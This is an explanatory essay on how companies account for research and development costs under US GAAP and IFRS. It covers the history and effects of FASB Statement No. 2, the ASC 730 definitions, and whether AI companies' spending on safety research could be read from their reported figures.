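# Research and development expense accounting and what the reported figures reveal

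## How research spending becomes a number in the accounts

Research and development expense is the cost of research and development that a company deducts when calculating its profit for a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Publicly traded companies report it in their accounts, often on its own line. Investors read it for hints about future products, and economists use it to study innovation. Tax authorities and defense buyers use their own definitions.

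Two companies can do identical research and publish quite different figures for it because they make different accounting decisions. What does a reported figure reveal about the research, and could companies report their spending on AI safety research in the same way? AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and on detecting failures and limiting the damage they cause. Outsiders want to know how much companies spend on it because the firms building the most capable systems also decide how much effort goes into making them safe. A spending figure would give outsiders something to compare with the companies' stated priorities.

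Without such a figure, readers have to judge from wording. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed its prospectus for a first public sale of shares in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded after a close reading that the company was downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on the prospectus's wording rather than a reported figure.

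### Expenses, assets and timing

An income statement covers a period of time. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a primer for investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares it to a staircase. Sales are at the top. One step down, the company subtracts the cost of producing what it sold. Further down, it subtracts operating expenses, which support the business but can't be linked directly to the items sold. The SEC's examples of these include the cost of researching new products. Profit or loss is at the bottom.

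On a single date, a balance sheet lists what a company owns, called its assets, and what it owes. The difference belongs to the shareholders.

Whether researchers' pay is recorded as an expense or an asset depends partly on what an asset is. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for US companies (US GAAP), defines an asset in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2021) as "a present right of an entity to an economic benefit". Paying for something doesn't make it an asset. A company uses a researcher's work at the same instant it receives it, so the work itself can be an asset only momentarily. But the work may create another asset or add value to one, and the accountant has to determine whether it did.

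Research spending may leave a company with something valuable. FASB accepts that a company can benefit economically from secret know-how, and keep others from doing so, without a legally enforceable right to it, so such know-how can meet the definition of an asset. But to appear in the financial statements, an item must also meet separate criteria, and the information must justify the cost of producing it.

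Companies account for research spending in one of two ways. Expensing means charging a cost against profit in the period the company incurs it. Capitalizing means recording the cost as an asset and charging it against profit over later periods. Accountants call this gradual charge depreciation when the asset is physical and amortization when it is intangible.

Suppose a small maker of laboratory sensors has sales of $2 million a year and total costs of $1.5 million, including one researcher's $200,000 salary. If the company expenses everything, its profit before tax is $500,000. If it instead capitalizes the salary and spreads it evenly over four years, only $50,000 of the salary reaches this year's income statement and profit before tax is $650,000, although the company has the same cash in the bank.

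If the researcher leaves after one year and nothing else changes, expensing gives a profit of $500,000 in the first year and $700,000 in each of the next three. Capitalizing gives $650,000 in each of the four years, for the same total of $2.6 million. If she stays, the capitalizing company's profit falls from $650,000 to $500,000 by the fourth year as charges for earlier years' work accumulate, and from then on the two treatments give the same profit. The balance sheets still differ, because the capitalizing company carries $300,000 of past research pay as an asset. The timing of the charges therefore matters most when spending is changing. A company whose research spending grows quickly looks more profitable if it capitalizes, for as long as the growth lasts.

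AI companies face the timing problem with much larger sums. According to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Anthropic used to buy most of its compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models, as a service from cloud providers. It recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases the equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and spreads the cost over time. The same training run could therefore reduce profit at a different pace depending on whether the company buys the compute as a service or leases the equipment.

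Net income, the bottom line of the income statement, can also be a poor guide to the state of a business. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) points out that it collected $3.93 billion in cash from operations. Most of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company's estimated value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss. Anyone interested in research spending has to look at the lines above net income.

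### The same costs, sorted two ways

On those higher steps a company can group its costs in two ways. An expense by function is a cost grouped by its purpose, such as research, selling or production. An expense by nature is a cost grouped by what the company bought, such as salaries, depreciation or computing. Here are the sensor maker's costs for one year, in thousands of dollars, with all of the researcher's salary under research:

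| | Production | Research | Selling and administration | Total by nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 350 | 300 | 250 | 900 |
| Materials | 280 | 20 | 0 | 300 |
| Computing | 40 | 90 | 20 | 150 |
| Depreciation | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 |
| Total by function | 750 | 450 | 300 | 1,500 |

A company that presents its costs by nature publishes the right-hand column, so readers see $900,000 of salaries but can't tell that the company does any research. If it presents them by function, it publishes the bottom row, which shows $450,000 of research without splitting it between people and machines. Profit is $500,000 either way. The cells inside the grid give the full breakdown, but companies mostly don't publish them.

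*Presenting operating expenses under IFRS 18 by nature, by function, or both?*, from the accounting firm BDO, lists research and development as a function, alongside cost of goods sold and administrative expenses. IFRS 18 is the newest presentation standard from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes IFRS, the accounting rules that most other large economies use. A company following IFRS 18 may group some expense lines by function and others by nature, but it must choose whatever gives the most useful summary. RSM UK's *Overview of IFRS 18 changes* adds that each line must use only one basis.

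Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, has drawn up sample accounts for an imaginary group that mixes the two. Research and development costs have their own line, 1.69 million in an invented currency, against revenue of 204.7 million. Dividing research expense by sales gives a research intensity of 0.8 percent, though some studies divide by market value instead. These figures don't show what the 1.69 million was spent on.

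One very large cost in Anthropic's filing, compute and infrastructure, is named for what the company bought. It came to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Training new models, answering paying customers and testing models for dangerous behavior all use compute, and the total alone doesn't show how much went to each.

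### Who writes the rules and who checks the result

FASB and the IASB write accounting standards but do not enforce them. For companies listed in the United States, the SEC does this. It requires regular filings, can ask for more information and can sue a company for misleading investors. US companies file under US GAAP, while foreign companies listed there may use IFRS.

Companies don't have to follow FASB's definition of an asset. It belongs to the board's concepts statements, which the trade publication The Accountant notes are "nonauthoritative" and guide the board when it writes standards. A separate 1974 rule, now ASC 730 in the accounting code, requires US companies to expense researchers' pay in most cases.

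The SEC does not vouch for the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The SEC's job is to see that companies disclose what the law requires, while an auditor, an independent accounting firm that the company hires and pays, checks the accounts against the evidence.

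An independent auditor examines a company's records, mostly by testing samples, and then gives an opinion on whether the financial statements and their notes follow the accounting rules in all material respects. The opinion covers the statements as a whole. It does not separately certify the research expense figure or assess the quality of the research.

An audit also does not cover every number in a filing. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic's annual accounts are audited but its results for the first nine months of 2026 are not. Revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in those nine months, so most of the business investors were being asked to value had developed since the last audit.

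"Material" has a particular meaning here. An error or omission is material if it would probably change or influence the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. Materiality also limits what goes into them in the first place: in FASB's *Concepts Statement 8 Chapter 5 Recognition and Derecognition* the decision to record an item is subject to it. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5 percent of profit before tax, which for the sensor maker is $25,000, and then adjust for circumstances. (A small error that turns a loss into a profit can matter a good deal.)

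The materiality threshold grows with the company and depends on what investors care about. A $50 million error in dividing up Anthropic's compute would be about half a percent of the half-year total, and an investor might reasonably ignore it. The same error might matter to someone trying to find out what a company spends on safety, if the whole safety budget were about that size.

### One salary, five choices

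The sensor maker pays its researcher $200,000, and so far all of it has counted as research. The company must make five decisions before it includes any of that salary in a published figure.

The first step is to decide which work counts as research. Her timesheets show that she spent 60 percent of her year designing a new sensor, 25 percent fixing faults in a sensor already in production and 15 percent training the sales staff. Under a strict definition of research, only the $120,000 for design work qualifies. The other $80,000 moves to production, selling and administration. The research line falls from $450,000 to $370,000, and profit doesn't change.

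Then the company chooses when to expense the $120,000, unless accounting rules set the timing. Under US GAAP, all of it is an expense this year. Under IFRS, a company must capitalize development costs once a project meets certain tests. Suppose the new sensor met those tests late in the year, and she then did $40,000 of design work. The company records that $40,000 as an asset on the balance sheet, which lowers this year's research expense to $330,000 and raises profit to $540,000.

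Once the new sensor is on sale, the company amortizes the $40,000 of the researcher's design pay that it capitalized, at $10,000 a year if it again chooses four years. It may include this charge in the cost of sales. If it does, the $40,000 never appears as research expense, even though designing a sensor is research.

Shared costs are harder to assign because they serve two or more purposes at once. Better timesheets can't divide them, so the company has to choose a rule. Some of her design hours, worth $20,000, went on test sessions that checked the new sensor and the current production batch together. The company splits them in half, which takes another $10,000 off the research line. It could have picked a third, or nothing. The split of the $150,000 computing bill also depends on the rule. By logged machine hours, research used 60 percent of it, or $90,000. The research group is three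 people out of ten, so a split by headcount would give it $45,000. With that rule the research line ends up at $275,000.

An AI company that tests a model before release faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. One test can show both that the model is unhelpful to customers and that it is dangerous, but the invoice for the compute is a single sum.

The last choice is how much detail to show. Most readers get a single line, perhaps with a note describing the accounting policy. The sensor maker's figure started at $450,000, but the company could report $275,000, lowering its research intensity from 22.5 percent of sales to just under 14 percent without changing its research. From the line alone, an outsider couldn't tell an accounting choice from a cut in research. Companies control only some of these choices. In the United States, accounting rule-writers took most of the decision about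 timing away from managers in 1974.

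## Why US companies have had to expense research since 1974

Until 1974 an American company could expense its research or capitalize some of it, and auditors accepted either. Accountants had argued about the choice for most of the century. In a 1909 textbook, Henry Rand Hatfield observed that a company wanting an invention can buy a patent from an outside inventor or put the inventor on its payroll. The price of the patent is the cost of an asset, so the inventor's salary arguably is too. Gellein and Newman (1973) reprinted the passage in *Accounting for research and development expenditures* and found that by the end of the First World War some companies were carrying small amounts of "experimental expense" forward as an asset.

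As research budgets grew, companies became warier of deferring research costs. In a 1939 survey of 106 companies, 87 expensed the cost of new products as they incurred it and only ten deferred it. Then in 1954 Congress let companies deduct research costs from taxable income at once. Companies didn't have to do the same in their published accounts, but Gellein and Newman thought the tax change had in practice ended deferral. For their study, the accounting profession sent 400 questionnaires to large research spenders. Of the 245 companies that replied, only a few still deferred any costs, though about two-thirds thought deferral might sometimes suit a new company.

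The case for deferral came from the matching principle, under which companies charge each cost in the same period as the revenue it helps to produce. Since research is meant to produce future revenue, its cost would be charged in later years. Gellein and Newman accepted this principle but did not follow it for most research. They argued that any way of spreading a laboratory's running costs over future years would be arbitrary, and that immediate expensing was also arbitrary but companies could at least apply it uniformly.

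They made an exception for large development projects, whose costs a company should defer if it met eight conditions. The project had to be well defined, formally approved by the board of directors, and documented as technically feasible. The company had to show that it could probably keep to its schedule, and had to estimate the amount and timing of the revenue. It could defer only costs incurred after approval, and only those it could assign to specific future periods or contracts. It also had to review the project regularly and write off any deferred costs that exceeded the expected revenue minus the cost of finishing and selling the product.

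The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, published this as Accounting Research Study No. 14 in February 1973. FASB, which took over the writing of accounting rules a few months later, chose a different approach.

### From the discussion memorandum to the rule

At the end of 1973 FASB issued a discussion memorandum, which set out the issues without proposing an answer. The AICPA's accounting standards division responded on February 28 with *Accounting for research and development and similar costs* (1974). FASB then published a draft rule that would require companies to expense all research and development except work that someone else had agreed to pay for.

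The draft drew 171 responses. FASB (1977) later counted the positions of selected groups to rebut a congressional staff study, which had accused the largest accounting firms and their clients of dominating the board. Major corporations favored expensing by 34 to 17 and large accounting firms by 6 to 3, while academics opposed it by 11 to 3. These counts are a poor measure of overall opinion, since people who dislike a draft are more likely to write in. The corporate count also covered only companies on *Fortune*'s lists of the largest, so it left out the small companies that had the most to lose.

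Statement No. 2 followed in October 1974 and took effect in 1975. The Board had considered four methods. Suppose a company spends $1 million on each of ten projects in one year. Two of them meet whatever conditions the rules set for capitalizing. At the start of the second year one of those two succeeds, giving a product that will sell for five years, and the other nine projects fail. In millions of dollars:

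| Method | Charged in year 1 | Carried at end of year 1 | Charged in year 2 | Carried at end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capitalize everything | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Capitalize what meets set conditions | 8 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hold everything in a special category until the outcome is known | 0 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

If the company capitalizes everything, it counts the nine failures as part of the cost of the one success. If it uses the special category, it doesn't have to guess which project will succeed, but it carries $10 million for a year and then has to write off $9 million.

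The third method was closest to what Gellein and Newman had recommended. The Board rejected it because it thought any set of conditions would require too much judgment to make companies comparable. This objection is serious because a manager who wants a higher profit this year has an incentive to find a project technically feasible.

### How well the reasons hold up

Appendix B of the Statement gives the Board's reasons for expensing all research and development costs, starting with failure rates. One study the Board cited found that fewer than 2 percent of new product ideas and fewer than 15 percent of development projects succeeded commercially.

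Those odds matter a great deal to a company with one project and much less to a company with many. If a company runs 100 independent projects, each with a 15 percent chance, it will end up with between 8 and 22 successes about 95 times in 100. It can be confident that the program will produce something, though not what the successes will be worth. Nix (1977), in *An Empirical Study of the Relationship Between Financial Accounting Measurements*, and research spending, a doctoral dissertation, objected that factories are uncertain too. Nix's example was a new copper refinery in Montana whose owner might have to close it if copper prices fell. Nobody proposed to expense refineries. (A failed refinery does at least leave machinery to sell, which a failed experiment usually doesn't.)

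The Board also argued that nobody had shown a direct link between research costs and specific later revenue, even with hindsight. It cited three studies of research-heavy industries that had mostly found no significant correlation between spending and later sales, earnings or market share. Nix answered with economists' estimates of the return on research, including more than 40 percent in petroleum and 50 percent in chemicals. These estimates are good evidence that research creates value, but the Board's point still holds for accounting, because an accountant can't use them to work out how much of one company's 1974 research spending to charge against its 1979 sales.

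The Board also argued, in a passage Nix quotes, that future benefits "cannot be measured with a reasonable degree of accuracy". This argument is weaker than it seems, because a balance sheet normally shows an asset at what it cost. The company needs to know that the benefits will probably exceed the cost and how long they will last, but it doesn't need to put an exact value on them.

Japanese data offer a test of whether companies can know even that much. Japan had no formal standard for research accounting before 2000, so companies could choose their method. *R&D Accounting and Innovation Signaling* (Motohashi, Takada and Tseng, 2025) examines 1,916 listed companies that held patents. From 1990 to 1996, about 11 percent of them capitalized some research. Of those, 96 percent gave the asset a life of five years, which looks more like a convention than a measurement, and they then wrote off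 about 28 percent a year, which implies a life of about 3.6 years. These figures favor the Board's position. But later patents more often cited the inventions of companies that capitalized more research, while the amount a company expensed had no such association, so managers apparently had some idea which projects were good.

The Board's last reason was that capitalized research would not help investors predict a company's earnings. It inferred this mainly from the uncertainty it had already described, so this argument is only as strong as the earlier ones. The case of the aircraft maker Lockheed supports the Board better than any of that reasoning. Lockheed had been carrying large development costs as an asset, mostly within its inventories, and it was doubtful that the company would recover them. Statement No. 2 made companies recalculate earlier years as if they had always expensed research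 and development. By Nix's account, this turned Lockheed's reported profit of $15.4 million for 1971 into a loss of $39.4 million, and its 1972 profit of $16.2 million into a loss of $7.2 million.

Cases like this may explain the rule better than the theory does. Nix thought the Board was mostly trying to stop companies from building up research assets and then writing them off all at once, which had shocked shareholders. Expensing everything prevents that. It also gives outsiders a figure close to what a company spent on research that year. A company that capitalized its research might report only the amortization of earlier years' spending, and readers would have to guess what it was spending now. This gives people reason to prefer expensing if they want to know how much work a company is putting into AI safety, rather than what the work is worth.

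### Did companies cut their research?

Few large companies had to change their accounting. Nix searched the accounts of large US corporations and found 21 that switched from capitalizing to expensing because of the Statement. The dissertation gives the number searched as 182 in one place and 400 in another, so the share was either 12 or 5 percent. Some of the 21 were very large, including Xerox, Honeywell and McDonnell Douglas, and together they spent almost $1.3 billion on research in 1974.

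The 1974 rule took no cash from companies, which could already deduct research immediately for tax. But it could still affect their research spending, because managers' bonuses and loan conditions often depend on reported profit. A sensor maker might report a profit of $650,000 if it capitalizes its researcher's salary, but $500,000 if it expenses it. If its bank can call in a loan when profit drops below $600,000, the accounting change alone puts the company in breach, and it could get its profit back above that level by dismissing the researcher. Before the rule was adopted, managers of companies that capitalized research told FASB they would cut it if they had to expense it.

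Average research spending at the 21 companies Nix studied fell from $60 million a year before the switch to expensing to $52 million after it. After adjustment for changes in sales and cash flow, the drop was 29 percent and statistically significant. But Nix had no comparison group. The test covered 1972 to 1975, which included an oil crisis and a recession, and companies that had always expensed research may have cut back just as much. Nix concluded that the results gave no sound basis for blaming the rule for the drop.

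Two papers in the 1980 volume of the *Journal of Accounting Research* compared companies that had to switch to expensing with companies that did not, and reached opposite conclusions about whether the switch affected research spending. Dukes, Dyckman and Elliott (1980), in *Accounting for Research and Development Costs*, paired about two dozen companies that had to switch with companies of similar sales in the same industry that had always expensed. Every company spent more than 1 percent of its sales on research. The change in research as a share of sales did not differ significantly between the two groups.

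Horwitz and Kolodny (1980), in *The Economic Effects of Involuntary Uniformity in the Financial Reporting of R&D Expenditures*, studied 43 small companies that had to switch to expensing research and whose shares traded outside the main stock exchanges. They matched each with a company that already expensed its research, using industry, sales, research intensity and earlier growth in research spending. The companies that had to switch cut their research spending significantly compared with their matches.

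Company size is the obvious explanation for the difference between the two results. Large companies have more ways to absorb a drop in reported profit, and a small company with a bank loan may have none. A 1984 paper by Elliott and colleagues tried to reconcile the results and again found cuts in research spending among smaller companies. Bazaz, in *The economic effects of FASB Statement No. 2 on small firms' R&D expenditures*, found sharp cuts among companies that had capitalized research. The cuts were deeper at companies with more debt and at those controlled by hired managers rather than owners. Bazaz found no difference between smaller and larger companies, but every company in the sample had fewer than 1,500 employees, so the study could hardly have detected one.

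Oswald, Simpson and Zarowin (2016) reviewed this literature in *Capitalization vs Expensing and the Behavior of R&D Expenditures* and judged it inconclusive. A study of two dozen pairs of companies can detect only a large effect. The "before" figures are unreliable because companies had no common definition of research before 1974, and some that capitalized it disclosed their amortization but not their spending. One critic estimated that Horwitz and Kolodny had misclassified more than a quarter of their companies. The most serious problem is that companies had chosen whether to capitalize, and those that did differed in more than size. They were less profitable even before the recession, and Elliott and colleagues found that some had begun cutting research before the rule took effect. A struggling company might have capitalized research to look healthier and then cut it because it was struggling.

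Oswald and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying a change in the opposite direction. When Britain adopted IFRS in 2005, companies that had been expensing development costs had to start capitalizing the ones that qualified, while companies that already capitalized them continued to do so. The first group then increased its research spending more than the second did. When the researchers repeated the test using other years as the date of the change, the difference disappeared. This makes the small-company results easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that American companies cut research in 1975.

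Japan required companies to expense all research from 2000. Motohashi and colleagues found that companies that had previously capitalized it applied for significantly more patents afterward, but the quality of their patents fell moderately. They suggest that companies have less reason to concentrate on their best projects when they can no longer highlight them on the balance sheet. Japanese companies relied more on bank loans than American ones did, so the result may not apply to the United States.

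The rule probably led some small and indebted American companies to cut research. There is little sign that it affected large ones much, since most of them were already expensing their research.

### Research bought from another company

Hatfield's puzzle about the inventor and the patent arose again when companies began buying other companies for their unfinished research. Suppose a drug company pays $300 million for a small firm, and appraisers attribute $200 million of the price to a drug still in trials. Accountants call this drug in-process research and development.

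For more than three decades, the buyer expensed the $200 million on the day of the purchase unless the research had an alternative future use. (The same test lets a company record equipment or materials bought for research as an asset if they can serve another purpose later.) This was consistent with Statement No. 2, but odd, because a company that had just paid $200 million for something immediately reported no asset from the purchase. The buyer took one large loss, which investors might disregard, and if the drug succeeded, none of the purchase price was deducted from its later profits. Buyers therefore had a motive to attribute as much of a purchase price as they could to unfinished research.

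FASB tried to change this in the late 1990s but gave up. According to BioCentury's *FASB trips up on R&D* (1999), the board couldn't reconcile the treatment of purchased research with two unrelated accounting rules at once, and it discussed reconsidering its overall position on research.

The Board eventually changed the rule only for research acquired with a business. Since 2009, a company that buys a business has recorded its unfinished research as an asset at estimated fair value. The buyer doesn't amortize the asset while the work continues, but must write it down if the prospects worsen. It starts amortizing the asset if the project succeeds and writes off whatever is left if it abandons the project. This treatment is close to the special category the Board rejected in 1974.

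The drug company now has a $200 million asset, while a rival that developed an identical drug in its own laboratories has none, because it expensed the work as it went along. The buyer also expenses the $50 million it spends finishing the trials, so its balance sheet includes only the part of the drug that it bought. If it had bought only the drug, rather than a whole business, it would generally have had to expense the price at once.

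The usual defense of treating purchased research differently is that a purchase has a price agreed between independent parties, which in-house research lacks. This answers only part of the measurement objection, because the parties agreed on $300 million for the whole firm, and an appraiser estimated the $200 million for the drug. A change of owner also doesn't make the trials more likely to succeed. If uncertainty is a good reason to keep research off the balance sheet, it applies to the purchased drug as well as the one developed in-house.

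A company that buys businesses for their research can report a much lower research expense on its income statement than one that does the same work itself. The 1974 rule still applies to in-house research. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025), a guide to US practice, traces the current guidance on research costs to Statement No. 2. In 2025, FASB was again asking for comments on when companies should record intangible assets.

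## What counts as research and development in US accounts

A US company that has to expense its research and development uses the definitions in ASC 730 to decide which work counts. Research is a planned search or critical investigation aimed at discovering new knowledge, in the hope that it will help create a new product or process or significantly improve an existing one. Development is turning research findings "or other knowledge" into a plan or design for such a product or process. It includes testing alternatives, building prototypes and running pilot plants.

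The definition depends on what the work aims at, so work can count even if the company discovers nothing. The product doesn't have to be new to the world either. In an example from KPMG, a drug company is preparing a generic version of a medicine that others have sold for years. The work counts because this company hasn't made the medicine before and doesn't yet have approval to sell it.

Companies performed $722 billion of research and development in the United States in 2023, of which 79 percent was development, 15 percent applied research and 6 percent basic research, which has no particular use in view. These figures come from *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, published by the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The NCSES survey has its own definition of research, but NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*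 shows that the survey borrows the accounting rule's list of exclusions.

### Where research stops

ASC 730 doesn't say how large an improvement must be to count as significant. It gives lists of examples instead, and many of the included activities have a close counterpart among the excluded ones:

| Typically research and development | Typically not |
|---|---|
| Testing to find or evaluate product alternatives | Quality control during commercial production, including routine testing |
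| Engineering that gets a design ready for manufacture | Engineering follow-through early in commercial production, and troubleshooting when production breaks down |
| Changing the design or formulation of a product | Seasonal design changes, and routine efforts to improve an existing product |
| Designing tools and molds that involve new technology | Routine design of tools and molds |
| Building and running a pilot plant too small for viable commercial production | Building, moving or starting up most other facilities |

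Laboratory research and the search for ways to apply its findings count as research and development. Adapting an existing capability to one customer's needs does not. Legal work on patents doesn't count either, although US tax rules treat the cost of obtaining a patent as a research cost.

Much of the table depends on whether commercial production has begun and whether the work is routine. An outsider could check when production began, but whether work is routine is a matter of judgment. If a product went on sale in June, the company would count an engineer's test as research in May and the same test as a production cost in July. By the same reasoning, an AI company's routine monitoring of a model already in use looks more like quality control than research, and a safety figure drawn only from research expense would probably leave it out.

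Some inventive work doesn't count as research and development because of where the company uses it. New processes for selling or administration are excluded, and the standard's example is an airline's computerized reservation system. Market research is also excluded. Mining and oil companies can't count exploration or drilling, but they can count the development of a better drilling technique. Separate accounting rules apply to software.

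Companies in regulated industries also have to classify the work of getting a product approved. KPMG generally treats this work as research and development until the product is approved, however likely approval is. A company that already sells a drug in one country and seeks approval in a second is still doing research and development, even if the second country usually approves the same drugs as the first. After approval, a study that could lead to a further approval is research, while ongoing compliance is usually a selling or administrative cost. KPMG warns that telling the two apart can take significant judgment.

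### Which costs go with the work

Once a company has identified its research activities, it collects their costs under five headings: personnel, contract services, indirect costs, materials and equipment, and intangible assets bought from others.

Personnel costs are the simplest to treat because companies immediately expense the salaries, wages and related costs of people doing research, even after showing that the product works.

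Contract services are research that the company pays others to do. The company records the expense as the contractor does the work, regardless of when the contractor bills for it. For a clinical trial, the company may have to estimate how much each site has done for each patient, sometimes before the site has reported.

ASC 730 requires companies to include "a reasonable allocation" of indirect costs but lets them choose the method. It excludes general and administrative costs unless they clearly relate to research. The reported figure therefore includes the rent on a laboratory but usually not the finance director's salary.

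A company can record research and development spending as an asset only if it is for equipment, materials or purchased intangibles that have an alternative future use. KPMG takes its detailed version of this test from an AICPA guide, which is influential but not binding. Under that version, the company must reasonably expect to use the item for another purpose and benefit from that use, and the item must be usable for that purpose in its present condition. The other use can be another research project if the company has identified the project but not yet started it.

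Suppose a company that makes blood-pressure monitors is designing a wrist model. At the start of the year, it buys two machines for the project at $500,000 each. One is a temperature chamber that could test any of its products, so the company records it as an asset and depreciates it over five years. The $100,000 of annual depreciation counts as research expense while researchers use the chamber. The other machine is a test rig built around the shape of the wrist monitor, and adapting it to anything else would cost too much. The company therefore immediately expenses the rig's price minus the $20,000 it expects to get for scrap. Although both machines cost the same and are used on the same project, this year's research expense includes $100,000 for the chamber and $480,000 for the rig.

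For a machine bought from someone else, KPMG presumes that an alternative use exists. The company can overturn this by showing that it will probably use the machine only on one project that was already under way.

Purchased intangibles get no such presumption, and the results can look strange. A library of molecules that a drug company will use for screening in current and planned projects passes the test. A compound fails if its possible use against other diseases depends on the success of the current trial. A compound already in use in three projects also fails if the company plans no fourth, since none of the three is a future use. It might have passed if the company had bought it before starting the third project.

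What counts as research and development can also depend on managers' intentions. US regulators issue vouchers that speed up the review of a drug, and companies can sell them to one another. A buyer generally records a voucher as an asset, because the voucher could be resold or used for a future project. But if the buyer has already committed the voucher to a current drug, it expenses the price immediately.

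### Research that someone else pays for

ASC 730 covers research that a company funds itself. Companies performed $722 billion of research in 2023. Others paid for $86 billion of it, including $32 billion from the federal government.

Under an ordinary research contract, the customer reports the research expense. PwC's *US GAAP*, a guide for drug and life-science companies, describes a company that hires a contractor to develop a compound. The contractor takes no risk during development, and the customer keeps full ownership. The customer counts the contractor's fee as a research cost. The contractor employs the scientists but treats their pay as a cost of fulfilling the contract, so its reported research expense excludes this work.

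When outside investors fund a company's own research project, the accounting depends on who loses money if the research fails. If the company has to repay the investors whatever the outcome, it records a debt and reports the research expense as its own. If it has to repay them only when the results are useful, the investors have taken the risk, and the company accounts for the arrangement as a contract to do research for someone else.

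Working out who carries the risk can require calculating probabilities. In one of KPMG's examples, an investor gives a drug company $100 million toward six drugs in mid-stage trials. The company will repay $150 million only when regulators approve the first drug, and will owe nothing for later approvals. The company puts the chance of at least one approval above 90 percent, which six independent drugs would reach if each had about a one-in-three chance. KPMG therefore treats the money as a loan, and the extra $50 million is generally interest rather than research expense. Accountants thus consider the combined odds of a group of projects when deciding whether a company owes money, although under the 1974 rule they disregard those odds when deciding whether its research is an asset.

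SEC staff also presume that a company will repay its funding if the company's related parties own 10 percent or more of the funder. The company can't rebut this presumption by showing that it couldn't afford to repay.

Collaborations between drug companies raise the same issue. In another KPMG example, a small biotech company licenses a drug to a larger one, which pays for the rest of its development. The same people do the same experiments either way, but a clause in the contract determines whose research it is. If the biotech has an option to buy back the results after approval, it is doing research for its partner. If the partner can make it buy back failed research for the amount of the funding, the biotech has borrowed the money and the research is its own.

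A company subtracts US government funding from its reported research expense when it promises the government only its best efforts, keeps the rights to the results and meets several other conditions. A company that spends $30 million on such a project and receives $20 million reports $10 million. If it doesn't meet the conditions, it may have to record the $20 million as revenue instead.

### One total, and what it leaves out

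A company must disclose the total research and development cost it charged to expense in each period for which it presents an income statement. ASC 730 doesn't require it to split that total by project or purpose, or even between research and development. The monitor maker can therefore combine the cost of making its monitors safer with the cost of making them cheaper and report only the sum.

The SEC also requires listed companies to explain significant changes in their results, including research expense, in the commentary that accompanies the accounts. According to KPMG, the SEC expects companies to break this explanation down, and in its letters to them it often asks for figures by product or program, by internal and external spending, or by type of cost. These details can be informative, but there is no standard breakdown that would let readers compare companies.

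The total also leaves out the cost of research equipment that the company has recorded as an asset and not yet depreciated. *Accounting for R&D* (Canace, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 184 experienced financial officers, and more than 90 percent said their company capitalized at least some research spending. On average, about 22 percent of annual research spending was capitalized. Company accounts also supported the finding that the practice is widespread, although academic papers often describe US companies as expensing all their research.

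The 22 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the government's data. NCSES found that companies spent $38 billion in 2023 on equipment, buildings, software and other assets for domestic research. The $722 billion total excludes those purchases but includes $26.6 billion of depreciation on research assets. Replacing the depreciation with the purchases gives total spending of about $733 billion, of which companies capitalized about 5 percent.

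Some of the gap may come from differences in what the two surveys measured. The largest spenders dominate the government total, which also excludes research abroad and assets that came with acquired businesses. The financial officers described their own companies, large or small. The government figure is probably the better guide to the national total, because it comes from a sample of about 42,500 companies, 71 percent of which gave complete answers. The survey of officers is better evidence that capitalizing is common than of how much companies capitalize.

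For the country as a whole, research expense in 2023 was only about $11 billion, or less than 2 percent, below research spending. This supports the view that expensing gives outsiders a figure close to what companies currently spend. The two figures are close because new capital purchases and depreciation on old ones roughly offset each other. That may not hold at a single company in the middle of a large building program, and an outsider can't easily correct for the difference. *The Role of Capital Expenditure in Innovation Investments*, a conference paper, notes that US GAAP doesn't require companies to separate research equipment from their other capital spending.

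A fall in research expense may therefore mean that a company has moved money from salaries to machines. In *R&D investments, capital expenditures, and earnings thresholds*, Canace, Jackson and Ma (2018) found that companies that narrowly reached an earnings threshold had unusually high capital spending, which on average offset their lower research expense.

### Ten costs at the monitor maker

The monitor maker might classify ten of its costs for the year as follows, with amounts in thousands of dollars. An asterisk marks the three that competent accountants could classify differently.

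| Cost | Amount | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' pay for designing the wrist monitor | 900 | Research |
| Outside clinic's trial of the wrist monitor, needed for approval | 600 | Research |
| Test rig that fits only the wrist monitor | 500 | Research 480, asset 20 |
| General-purpose temperature chamber | 500 | Asset, with 100 of depreciation to research this year |
| Routine testing of finished monitors | 250 | Production |
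| Survey of what customers want | 80 | Selling |
| Lawyers' fees for a patent application | 70 | Selling and administration |
| Redesign that makes an existing monitor's battery last a third longer* | 300 | Research or production |
| Follow-up study of a monitor already on sale* | 200 | Research or selling and administration |
| Rent on a building that all departments share* | 400 | Split between research and the rest |

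The battery redesign counts as research and development if extending battery life by a third is a significant improvement, and as a production cost if it is part of the routine effort to keep an old product competitive. Customers might well consider the improvement significant, but if the company has extended battery life a little every year for a decade, an accountant could reasonably call the redesign routine.

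The share of the rent charged to research depends on the method of allocation. The laboratories take up half the floor space but hold a quarter of the staff, so research is charged $200,000 if the rent is divided by floor space and $100,000 if it is divided by headcount.

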